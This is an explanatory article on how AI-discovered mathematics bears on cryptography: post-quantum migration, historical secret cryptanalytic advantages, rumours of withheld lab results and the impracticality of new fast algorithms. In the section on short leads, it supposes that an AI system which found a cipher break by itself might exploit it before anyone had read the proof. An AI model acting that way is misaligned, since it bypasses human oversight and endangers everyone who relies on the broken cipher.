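A practical attack on a key-agreement method would expose past traffic as well as future traffic, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the attack exists. Cloudflare calls this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years and the hospital needs five years to change its encryption. The last records it sends under the old system will still be sensitive 30 years from now, so a break at any time in those 30 years would do harm.

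An attacker who could forge digital signatures might pass off malicious software as an official update, impersonate a bank's website or spend other people's cryptocurrency. But a forgery only works while somebody's device still accepts the old signature scheme, so engineers have been quicker to replace key agreement than signatures, as Ryan notes. The US government's deadlines follow the same order. A June 2026 memo from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems must move by 2035. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that changes can take years because many applications and devices carry their own separate cryptography.

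Replacing cryptography is slow even for a willing and expert company. Cloudflare turned on quantum-resistant encryption by default in 2022, and more than 65% of the human traffic it receives now uses that encryption. The company doesn't expect to finish replacing digital signatures until 2029, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. An attacker with a practical method could therefore have several years to use it, even if everyone learned of the attack on the first day.

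Such an attacker would rarely need to defeat the mathematics, though, because it is usually easier to trick an employee into giving up a password or to exploit a mistake in a program. A cipher offers no protection if the attacker controls the phone on which someone reads the message. AI has also made programming mistakes easier to exploit. Before its two mathematical attacks, Anthropic's model had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. Ryan thinks organisations face a greater risk from making a mistake while hurriedly changing their ciphers than from the new lattice attack.

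A mathematical break has advantages over a stolen password. The attacker can work on recorded traffic without touching the victim's computer, so there may be nothing to detect, and the same method works against everyone who uses the cipher. The value of these advantages depends heavily on who has the break. A government that has stored other countries' messages for years could gain a lot from them, while a criminal who wants money quickly gains little.

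### How defenders can respond

The simplest protection against an unexpected break is to use two kinds of mathematics at once. In a hybrid system, two computers agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older method, then mix both into the key that encrypts their messages, so an attacker has to break both methods. If each had a 10% chance of being broken within some period, and the risks were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 1%. A quantum computer makes the risks less independent, because it could break most of the older methods at once. Some hybrids should therefore pair two quantum-resistant methods from different branches of mathematics.

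A few alternatives exist. NIST has picked HQC, a key-agreement method built on different mathematics, as a backup (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Signatures can rely on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. But a method built on less familiar mathematics may not be safe. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, used an unusual branch of mathematics, and researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. Some uses also have few alternatives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told researchers after the November release that systems for computing on encrypted data badly need another foundation, at least as a backup.

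Engineers can also make ciphers easy to replace. If programs get their key-agreement method from a central library instead of each containing a copy of ML-KEM, one update can change the method in all of them. This reduces the years of exposure after a method is broken, but doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no hardness assumption. The sender adds a random key to the message, symbol by symbol. If the message is the digit 4 and the key is 9, the sum is 13, and the sender transmits only the last digit, 3. An eavesdropper who sees 3 learns nothing, because each of the ten possible messages fits exactly one of the ten equally likely keys. This is true even for a perfect mathematician with unlimited computing power. But the key must be random, as long as all the messages combined, never reused, and delivered securely in advance.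 This is feasible for two embassies with a courier but not for a shopper and a website. The pad also doesn't stop someone from altering a message on the way, so it needs separate authentication.

Provers may be the most useful defence. HAWK's weakness came to light while it was still a candidate, so the only harm was embarrassment. Defenders also have to deal with false alarms. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have been much more serious than Anthropic's later result. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by August 15 three researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work and that no repair to the analysis would save it. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) describes a claimed break of ML-KEM in May that also failed after experts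 examined it. Refutations like these keep engineers from abandoning good ciphers in a panic, and provers could help experts refute false claims sooner.

Cryptographers disagree about how reassuring this is. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that attacks by the best AI models should be encouraged, because only surviving them would make people trust cryptography more. Scott Aaronson told the same programme that the field is in "a period of enormous volatility", and worries that later technology will exploit the weakness in structured lattices. Both can be right. A cipher that survives an attack by a superhuman prover deserves more trust than one that only people have attacked, provided the attack was serious and the result is public. The review group has therefore asked the laboratories to publish their failed attacks too, including which systems they attacked and how much effort they put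 into each attempt. So far it has only the laboratories' own accounts of what they have tried.

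## Secret mathematical advantages and how long they lasted

An AI laboratory that kept a cryptographic discovery secret would be doing what governments did several times in the twentieth century. Enough of those secrets have come out to show roughly how long each lasted and what its holder gained.

### Enigma

In the autumn of 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau put Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician, to work on the German army's Enigma machine. Enigma passed each letter through a plugboard and three rotors, which moved as the operator typed. To start a message, the operator chose three letters and typed them twice, starting from a setting that all operators shared that day. The first and fourth letters of the message were therefore two encryptions of the same letter. If one message had D first and V fourth, and another had V first and P fourth, Rejewski could link D to V and V to P.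 Sixty or more messages were usually enough to complete these chains for the whole alphabet.

Rejewski described the Enigma machine with equations whose unknowns were permutations, or rearrangements of the alphabet. One stood for the plugboard, one for the fastest rotor and one for the other parts, and he could not in practice solve for all of them. But Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, had sold documents to French intelligence, which passed them to Warsaw. They included the daily settings for September and October 1932, which gave Rejewski the plugboard connections. He guessed the order of the wires between the keyboard and the rotors, and within weeks he worked out the wiring inside the rotors. He later called the stolen material decisive.

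The Poles still had to find new settings every day. The plugboard renames the letters in a chain without changing the chain's length. This mathematical fact let the Poles ignore the plugboard's roughly 100 billion settings and compare the chain lengths with a catalogue of 6 × 26³ = 105,456 rotor settings. The catalogue took them more than a year to compile.

The Germans changed their Enigma procedure in September 1938, and the Poles built six machines to search for the settings. That December the Germans added two rotors, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles worked out the new wiring but could not afford ten times as much equipment. In July 1939, weeks before the German invasion, they gave everything they knew to Britain and France. By the end of the war Britain had about 200 codebreaking machines and nearly 9,000 people at Bletchley Park, its main centre.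 Commanders protected the secret with cover stories, for example by sending a plane to "discover" a ship whose position they already knew. German forces used Enigma until the surrender, and the public did not learn that the Allies had broken it until the 1970s.

### Public-key methods at GCHQ

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In his 1987 paper *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, he describes how he came to doubt that two people need a shared secret before they can communicate securely. He got the idea from a wartime telephone project in which the receiver added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so the receiver took part in the scrambling.

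In 1970 Ellis used three imaginary tables to show that a public-key cipher could exist. The receiver picks a secret number, looks up a matching public number in one table and sends it. The sender uses another table to combine the public number with the message, and the receiver recovers the message using the last table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper with copies of all three would still have too much to search to recover the message. Nobody could have built tables of that size, so Ellis still had no practical way to make such a cipher.

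In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a newly recruited number theorist, supplied a method that was a special case of what became RSA. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers in public. Suppose they use powers of 3 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. One picks the secret number 4 and sends the remainder of 3⁴, which is 13. The other picks 6 and sends the remainder of 3⁶, which is 15. The first then raises 15 to the 4th power, the second raises 13 to the 6th, and both get a remainder of 16, which is their key. An eavesdropper has to recover the 4 or the 6 from the numbers sent, which is very hard when the numbers are as large as those used in practice.

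GCHQ did almost nothing with any of this. The arithmetic was slow on the hardware of the time, and Williamson put off writing up his simplest version until August 1976, partly because he could not prove that such methods were secure. Diffie and Hellman published the same key exchange that year, and RSA followed in April 1977. GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, a few weeks after his death. Ellis and his colleagues do not seem to have thought of digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman described in their first paper on the subject, and secrecy kept the idea from outsiders who might have seen other uses for it.

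### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had advised on the design. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen eight lookup tables at the cipher's centre, and many outsiders suspected a back door.

The real reason was an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how the difference changes. Suppose the inputs are 1011 and 1001, which differ only in the third bit. A cipher might combine each with the key bits 0110 by flipping every bit where the key has a 1. The results, 1101 and 1111, still differ only in the third bit, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. Only the cipher's lookup tables make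 the difference uncertain. If a table produces some differences more often than others, the attacker can use that bias to help work out the key.

Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. To resist it, the team chose tables in which no input difference leads to any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage.

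Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. The best pattern they found in DES covers two rounds and holds with probability of about 1/234. The attack on the full cipher requires the pattern to hold six times in a row, so it needs about 234⁶, or roughly 2⁴⁷, chosen messages. Eight messages were enough to break a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. The NSA could have used the attack for at least 16 years on ciphers whose designers had never heard of it, but whether it did is not public.

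### A correction without an explanation

The NSA also designed SHA, a hash function with a 160-bit output. NIST published it in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 with a version containing one small change, because the NSA had found a flaw that it would not describe.

A hash function fails if someone can produce a collision, which is a pair of files with the same fingerprint. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts for a 160-bit fingerprint. SHA expands each block of sixteen 32-bit words into 80 words. In the original version, each bit of a new word depended only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker could study one position at a time, with only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns to consider. The correction rotates each new word by one bit, which mixes the positions.

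In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that exploits this separation. It finds collisions in the original SHA in about 2⁶¹ operations, roughly half a million times fewer than expected, and does not work on the corrected version. The NSA very probably had this kind of flaw in mind, though it has not confirmed this.

### The forged certificate in Flame

In May 2012 researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread within a network by posing as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forgers had prepared two certificates, one harmless and one forged, with the same fingerprint under MD5, an older hash function. They got a Microsoft server to sign the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the forged one. They also had to get the timing right,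 because the harmless certificate's serial number depended on the millisecond in which the server issued it.

Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, found that the collision came from an unpublished variant of the attack. But he and his colleagues had publicly forged an MD5 certificate in 2008, and the server was still using MD5 when it signed Flame's certificate in February 2010. The forgers' secret mathematics may have helped them less than Microsoft's delay in replacing a function known to be weak. Microsoft blocked the certificates within a week of the announcement. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame, which neither government confirmed.

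### What set the length of each lead

| Secret | Holder | How long | What the holder did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of Enigma | Poland, later its allies | December 1932 to May 1945: 12 years, with gaps | Read German messages | Germany lost the war |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ | November 1973 to April 1977: 3 years 5 months | Almost nothing | Independent discovery |
| Public key exchange | GCHQ | 1974 to 1976: about 2 years | Almost nothing | Independent discovery |
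| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | By 1974 to 1990: at least 16 years | Strengthened DES; other uses unknown | Independent discovery |
| Flaw in SHA | NSA | By 1995 to 1998: at least 3 years | Corrected the standard | Independent discovery, if it was the same flaw |
| MD5 variant in Flame | Probably a government | By February 2010 to June 2012: over 2 years | Spread spyware | Investigators found it in use |

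Independent discovery ended four of the six leads, and it comes sooner when more capable people are looking. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside group would need 40 years on average to find a result, with the same chance every year. With two groups, the first discovery would come after 20 years on average, and with twenty groups, after two years. Few people outside governments studied ciphers when IBM designed DES, but many more did by the time of SHA.

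Using a secret can also reveal it. Flame ended up on the computers of people who had every reason to analyze it. The Allies' break of Enigma stayed secret because they could read intercepted radio messages without touching a German machine, and because they took care to hide what they knew.

The value of a lead depends on whether the holder can act on it. GCHQ had a clear lead in public-key methods but gained almost nothing from it. In 1938 the Poles had the mathematics to break Enigma but too few machines. The table can only include secrets that came out. Any that are still secret have lasted longer than it would suggest.

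### Two laboratories, the same weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic have reached several results at almost the same time. In *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI dates its own refutation to the same day. Both refutations were public by October 27. Anthropic has a Lean proof but says that people understand only parts of the paper. The run produced about one nine-thousandth as many tokens as OpenAI's agents did on Navier–Stokes, so a third company with a similar model could probably have afforded it.

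On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with Lean versions and that, from what little he understands so far, the techniques look similar. Anthropic's result is stronger. It shows that the number of steps required for a certain calculation on an n × n table of numbers grows at least as fast as an exponential in (log n)^(4/3), compared with (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's result.

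A shared release date does not show that both laboratories found the proof that day. Either could have held it for weeks and published once the other did, to avoid losing credit. The matching dates for the Exponential Time Hypothesis are better evidence, but they come from the companies themselves.

The discoveries also may not be independent. OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours about related work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to September 1, a week before the announcement. AlphaEvolve likewise did better once researchers told it that a good construction existed. Learning that a rival has solved a problem may therefore be enough to end the rival's lead, even if nobody leaks the method. OpenAI, unlike GCHQ, wanted credit and was in a hurry to get it. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published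 machine-checkable proofs* reports that the company announced the result on a press call before it had published the proof.

The release of Anthropic's lattice papers shows how hard it is to keep even the existence of a result secret. The company shared the papers with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The details stayed secret until publication, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA.

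### What the laboratories may be withholding

Much of the public discussion goes back to Scott Aaronson, who wrote in a comment on his blog on November 24 that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them, and has since struck the comment through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the laboratories had at least one cryptographic "bombshell", but was much less sure what it was.

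Aaronson (2026) was more precise in *Every call* on November 27. He said he had specific information that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result, which would not put any cipher in use in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of breaks that would be dangerous if real, but had nothing specific to support them. He took these rumours seriously because earlier ones about the laboratories' mathematics had turned out to be right.

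The lattice papers came out three days later and fit his description of the theoretical result closely. On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). If the official is right, there is at least one result beyond those in the papers, and a few people outside the laboratories know what it is. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" and that it was "a big deal" (WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

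It is unclear how serious the discovery is. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, the NSA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. This does not rule out a narrow threat or a later one. Because the NSA is telling people to move to the new quantum-resistant standards, the weakness is probably in older systems, but nobody has confirmed this.

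A fast factoring method remains a rumour, as does the claim that a laboratory has broken 2,048-bit RSA. An app developer posted that claim on November 28, and Elon Musk helped to spread it by replying that he had heard it too. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* relays a report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". If the report is accurate, OpenAI takes the possibility seriously, but this does not show that it has found a way to break encryption.

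Hours before Anthropic published on November 30, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and officials from three federal bodies. MeriTalk reports that they asked whether advanced models might break encryption and what agencies would need to protect federal networks. The committee also scheduled an open hearing for December 10. Its notice, *Not If, But When*, lists four witnesses, none of them from an AI laboratory.

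### What a lead of a few weeks is worth

If rivals find the same things within days, no laboratory can count on the years that the NSA had with differential cryptanalysis. Suppose that a rival needs 30 days on average to match a discovery, with the same chance every day. The lead then has about a 63% chance of lasting two weeks. With three such rivals, the chance falls to about 25%. (The 30 days is a guess.)

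Two weeks could still be long enough. In the imaginary attack on RSA-2048 described earlier, one computer broke a key in about nine seconds, a rate of more than 130,000 keys in two weeks. Bletchley Park had to recruit thousands of people and build its machines, whereas a laboratory that already runs 10,000 agents could put them to work the same day. At a congressional hearing in June, Representative Andy Ogles said that the best models can find and exploit unknown software flaws "at machine speed" (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He was talking about programming mistakes and making a political case, but an attacker would need much the same skills to use a mathematical break. An AI system that found a break by itself, as Claude reportedly found its algorithm in October, might be able to act before anyone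 had read the proof.

However fast it works, a laboratory still needs intercepted messages to decrypt. It presumably has no store of them, so the same two weeks would be far more useful to an intelligence agency. Forging signatures doesn't require intercepted messages, but somebody may notice the forgeries. For example, anyone who emptied a large number of cryptocurrency wallets would reveal the break within hours.

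Two laboratories that find the same way to break a cipher on the same day have no advantage over each other, but both have one over everyone who still uses the cipher. That advantage can outlast the secret, because systems stay vulnerable after publication until defenders change them. Flame's forgers got their certificate more than a year after researchers had publicly shown how to forge one.

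## Faster algorithms on paper and in use

The quantum attack on lattices described earlier is fast in theory but useless at the key sizes people use. Computer scientists know this gap between theoretical and practical speed well from other algorithms. It affects how much leverage superhuman mathematics would give an AI system, because much of what the laboratories announced in October and November 2026 concerns how fast computers can do basic calculations, some of which run constantly in every data centre.

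### Why a better exponent can bring no gain

Suppose an old method takes a·n^α steps on an input of size n, and a new one takes b·n^β steps, with β smaller than α. The new method wins once b·n^β is less than a·n^α, which happens when

n > (b/a)^(1/(α − β)).

The right-hand side is the crossover size, the input size above which the asymptotically faster algorithm beats the older one. If the new method's constant is 1,000 times larger, the crossover size is 1,000 when its exponent is lower by 1, but 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, when its exponent is lower by only 0.1. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic when its crossover size is far larger than any input that will ever occur.

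### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices to draw graphics, simulate physical systems and train neural networks. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the method taught in school takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the answer.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can apply the method again inside each block. It can do this ten times for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the totals as 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) multiplications for the school method and 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) for Strassen's. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, instead of n³.

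Later work brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by methods that nobody uses in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. An n^2.25 method whose constant factor is K times Strassen's is faster only for matrices with more than K^(1/0.557) rows. For K = 1,000 that is about 240,000 rows. A matrix of that size has nearly 60 billion entries, which a large computer can hold. For K = 10¹⁰ the threshold is about 10¹⁸ rows, and all the computers on Earth together could not store the matrix.

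OpenAI's original proof gives no K because it shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, notes that the argument supplies "no competitive finite matrix size". Within weeks, Pass (2026) filled this gap with an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

The construction starts with polynomials. To multiply a polynomial A by P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, Pass multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. When the results are shifted by the right powers of z and added, everything in the middle cancels. What remains is AP₁ at one end and the last product at the other, and if they are far enough apart, part of one more product fits into the gap between them. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables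 turns it into a method for matrices, with an exponent that can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, just below the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. But getting near these values takes many variables and many rounds, and Pass says the algorithm "remains 'galactic'" because its constants are enormous.

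The upper bound is well supported. A Lean proof covers it for the complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) uses different tools to rederive it for every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) reaches the same general result.

The lower bound, which OpenAI released on November 24, has had much less scrutiny. It says that any circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, circuits smaller than an older theorem permits could check several lists for repeated entries. The Lean version covers only circuits without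 division. OpenAI had announced no independent review by November 25, and Xataka notes that the company had withdrawn three papers in October over a sign error. Together, the upper and lower bounds would make the exponent exactly 9/4. Aaronson accepts the result, though he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

If the lower bound is right, no machine will ever find a method with a smaller exponent. The bound is much less informative for matrices of ordinary size. For 1,024 rows, it implies only that a method needs at least about 3 million multiplications, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. The theorem doesn't help determine whether any real method comes near that number.

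### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that all the formula's conditions hold. The conditions are called clauses, and each has at most three variables. For example, three of the eight ways to set x, y and z satisfy the clauses "x or y or not z", "not x or z" and "not y or not z", and one of them is to make x and z true and y false. Many problems in scheduling, chip design and logistics translate into 3-SAT.

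Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists a randomised method that takes about 1.308ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, this reduces the work from about 10³⁰ steps to under 10¹². The growth is still exponential, since 1.308ⁿ is about 2^(0.387n).

Impagliazzo and Paturi (2001) studied how small the number in front of n in the exponent can be. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), first proposed in 1999, is that there is some positive number s such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(sn) steps on the hardest formulas. Refuting it requires showing that the exponent can fall below every positive multiple of n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that achieves this.

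Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions instead of looking for one. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), an unreviewed paper written with Anthropic's Claude models, gives the clearest outline of it. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a string of bits on the link between each pair of nodes. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of the strings that meet there. Every setting of all the bits picks out one number from each table. Multiplying these numbers for each setting and adding up the products gives the number of solutions.

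The order of the additions makes a large difference. Adding up f(x)g(y) term by term for 1,000 values of x and 1,000 values of y takes a million multiplications, but summing f and g separately and then multiplying the totals takes one. In a network where every node is linked to every other, no single order is fast enough. The algorithm instead rewrites the sum, without approximation, as a combination of other sums, some added and some subtracted, that each have a fast order. It then merges the nodes into groups and applies the same idea to the merged network.

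Each level of this procedure divides the exponent by √2 but needs the square of the number of nodes. Squaring K doubles log K, so the total saving grows only as the square root of log K. This is the origin of the square root in Anthropic's bound for n variables,

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

This is also why the algorithm is so far from practical. With 4 nodes at the start, ten levels would divide the exponent by 32 but need 4¹⁰²⁴ nodes, a number with more than 600 digits.

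OpenAI's proof uses other techniques. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali. Kintali's version begins with sparsification, a standard step that replaces one formula with many formulas that each have few clauses. For any positive ε, it gives an algorithm with a running time of 2^(εn) times a polynomial.

Neither result settles whether P equals NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^√n time, which would refute ETH but still grows faster than every polynomial.

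### What reviewers have checked

Both refutations come with Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker statement than its manuscript, with (log log n)² in the exponent instead of log log n, according to Popular AI and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker statement still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's page for *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* labels the text as mainly AI-generated.

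Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years. They plan a readable account and an online conference before the end of 2026. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three researchers spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before its release. Williams would have preferred academics, rather than OpenAI, to choose who took charge of the proof.

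At the end of October, outside researchers had not yet verified the proofs, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Specialists have since written about them with different degrees of confidence. A group at MIT called its follow-up *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still says that the two companies "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Two Lean proofs by different methods are strong evidence against the hypothesis, and the review is unlikely to overturn both.

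### How large a formula would have to be

The O in Anthropic's bound omits a constant that strongly affects the crossover size. If c is that constant and logarithms are base 2, the new algorithm beats 2ⁿ when c · log log n is less than √log n. With c = 1, both sides equal 4 when log n is 16, so the crossover size is 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 variables. The table shows the crossover size for other values of c. All of the values of c are illustrative.

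| Exponent of the new algorithm | Crossover size against 2ⁿ |
|---|---|
| n log log n / √log n | 2¹⁶, about 65,000 variables |
| 2n log log n / √log n | 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ |
| 12n log log n / √log n | About 10^9,700 |
| n (log log n)² / √log n | 2^65,536, about 10^19,700 |

Doubling the constant moves the crossover from a formula that fits on a laptop to one with nearly as many variables as the observable universe has atoms. The last row has the form that OpenAI proved in Lean. The extra log log n doesn't affect the refutation, but it moves the crossover more than multiplying the constant by 12 does.

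The crossover also depends on the method used for comparison. Trying every setting is a weak method, and against one that takes 1.308ⁿ steps, the crossover for c = 1 rises from 65,000 variables to about 10¹⁶⁷. Even this comparison assumes the hardest possible formulas. Engineers already solve chip-design formulas with millions of variables, because ordinary solvers use the structure of these formulas.

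News reports put the real crossover above 10^10,000 variables, a figure that *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) attributes to Anthropic's own analysis. But Majdoddin cites a different remark from Anthropic's paper, that one of its bounds beats exhaustive search only when log m is above 8,000, where m is the number of clauses. If the log is base 2, that is about 10^2,400 clauses. The news figure is much closer to 2^33,858, or about 10^10,192, which Majdoddin calculated from the published algorithm. Tulsyan had obtained the same number in a note the day before. So the calculation behind the figure is public, even if Anthropic also gave the figure somewhere else.

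That number applies only to formulas with one clause per variable, which are usually easy. With 4.26 clauses per variable, close to where random formulas tend to be hardest, Tulsyan's figure is 2^552,040 clauses. For formulas with any number of clauses, Majdoddin's estimate is 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. OpenAI's main algorithm is no better, since it tries every setting below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. GeekWeek mentions a crossover of 10 million variables from an analysis it doesn't name, which is inconsistent with all the other figures.

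The refutation has nevertheless started to produce other algorithms on paper. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether at most k changes to a network can turn it into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Biologists use versions of it to group genes. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to convert any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for this problem, so Cluster Editing now has a subexponential algorithm too, though with the same enormous sizes.

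Other problems don't benefit even in theory. If the solution has to be connected, as in choosing sites for a communications network, the obvious translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables. Anthropic's bound then has an exponent of roughly n · √log n · log log n, which is more than n, so the conversion cancels everything the new algorithm saved.

Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. Williams agreed that the result is theoretical but thought it opened the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)). The crossover sizes support Impagliazzo's view of this algorithm but don't contradict Williams, who was talking about algorithms nobody has found yet.

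### Improvements that reached use

AI systems have already made computers faster, but mostly through changes of little theoretical interest. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, a program that rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, describes a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while most of its processors sit idle, and the rule tries to avoid such mismatches. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, which would equal 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

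AlphaEvolve also improved kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. It sped up one matrix-multiplication kernel by 23% by finding better ways to cut large matrices into pieces, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, used in the attention step of a language model, by 32%.

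In a purely mathematical result from the same paper, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where using Strassen's method twice takes 49. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this saves about 10% of the multiplications. But it also changes the number of additions, and the time a chip spends moving data can easily cancel out a saving of that size. The scheduling rule was not a historic mathematical result, but it was in production for more than a year before Google announced it.

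AlphaDev, an earlier Google DeepMind program, built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, with rewards for correctness and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers needs 17 instructions instead of 18, because an earlier comparison makes part of a later one unnecessary. The team added its routines to a standard library for the programming language C++ and published the work in *Nature* in 2023. They reported speed gains of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev could not have improved the asymptotic running time of sorting by comparison, because mathematicians proved long ago that it can't fall below about n log n. Its routines were still useful because programs sort short lists all the time, often as a step in sorting longer ones.

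Asymptotic improvements can be just as useful when the constants are small, as with the fast Fourier transform. A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about N² operations for N samples. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about N log N. For a million samples this is roughly 50,000 times fewer operations, and even for 64 samples about ten times fewer. Engineers adopted it almost at once, partly because the US government wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic signals.

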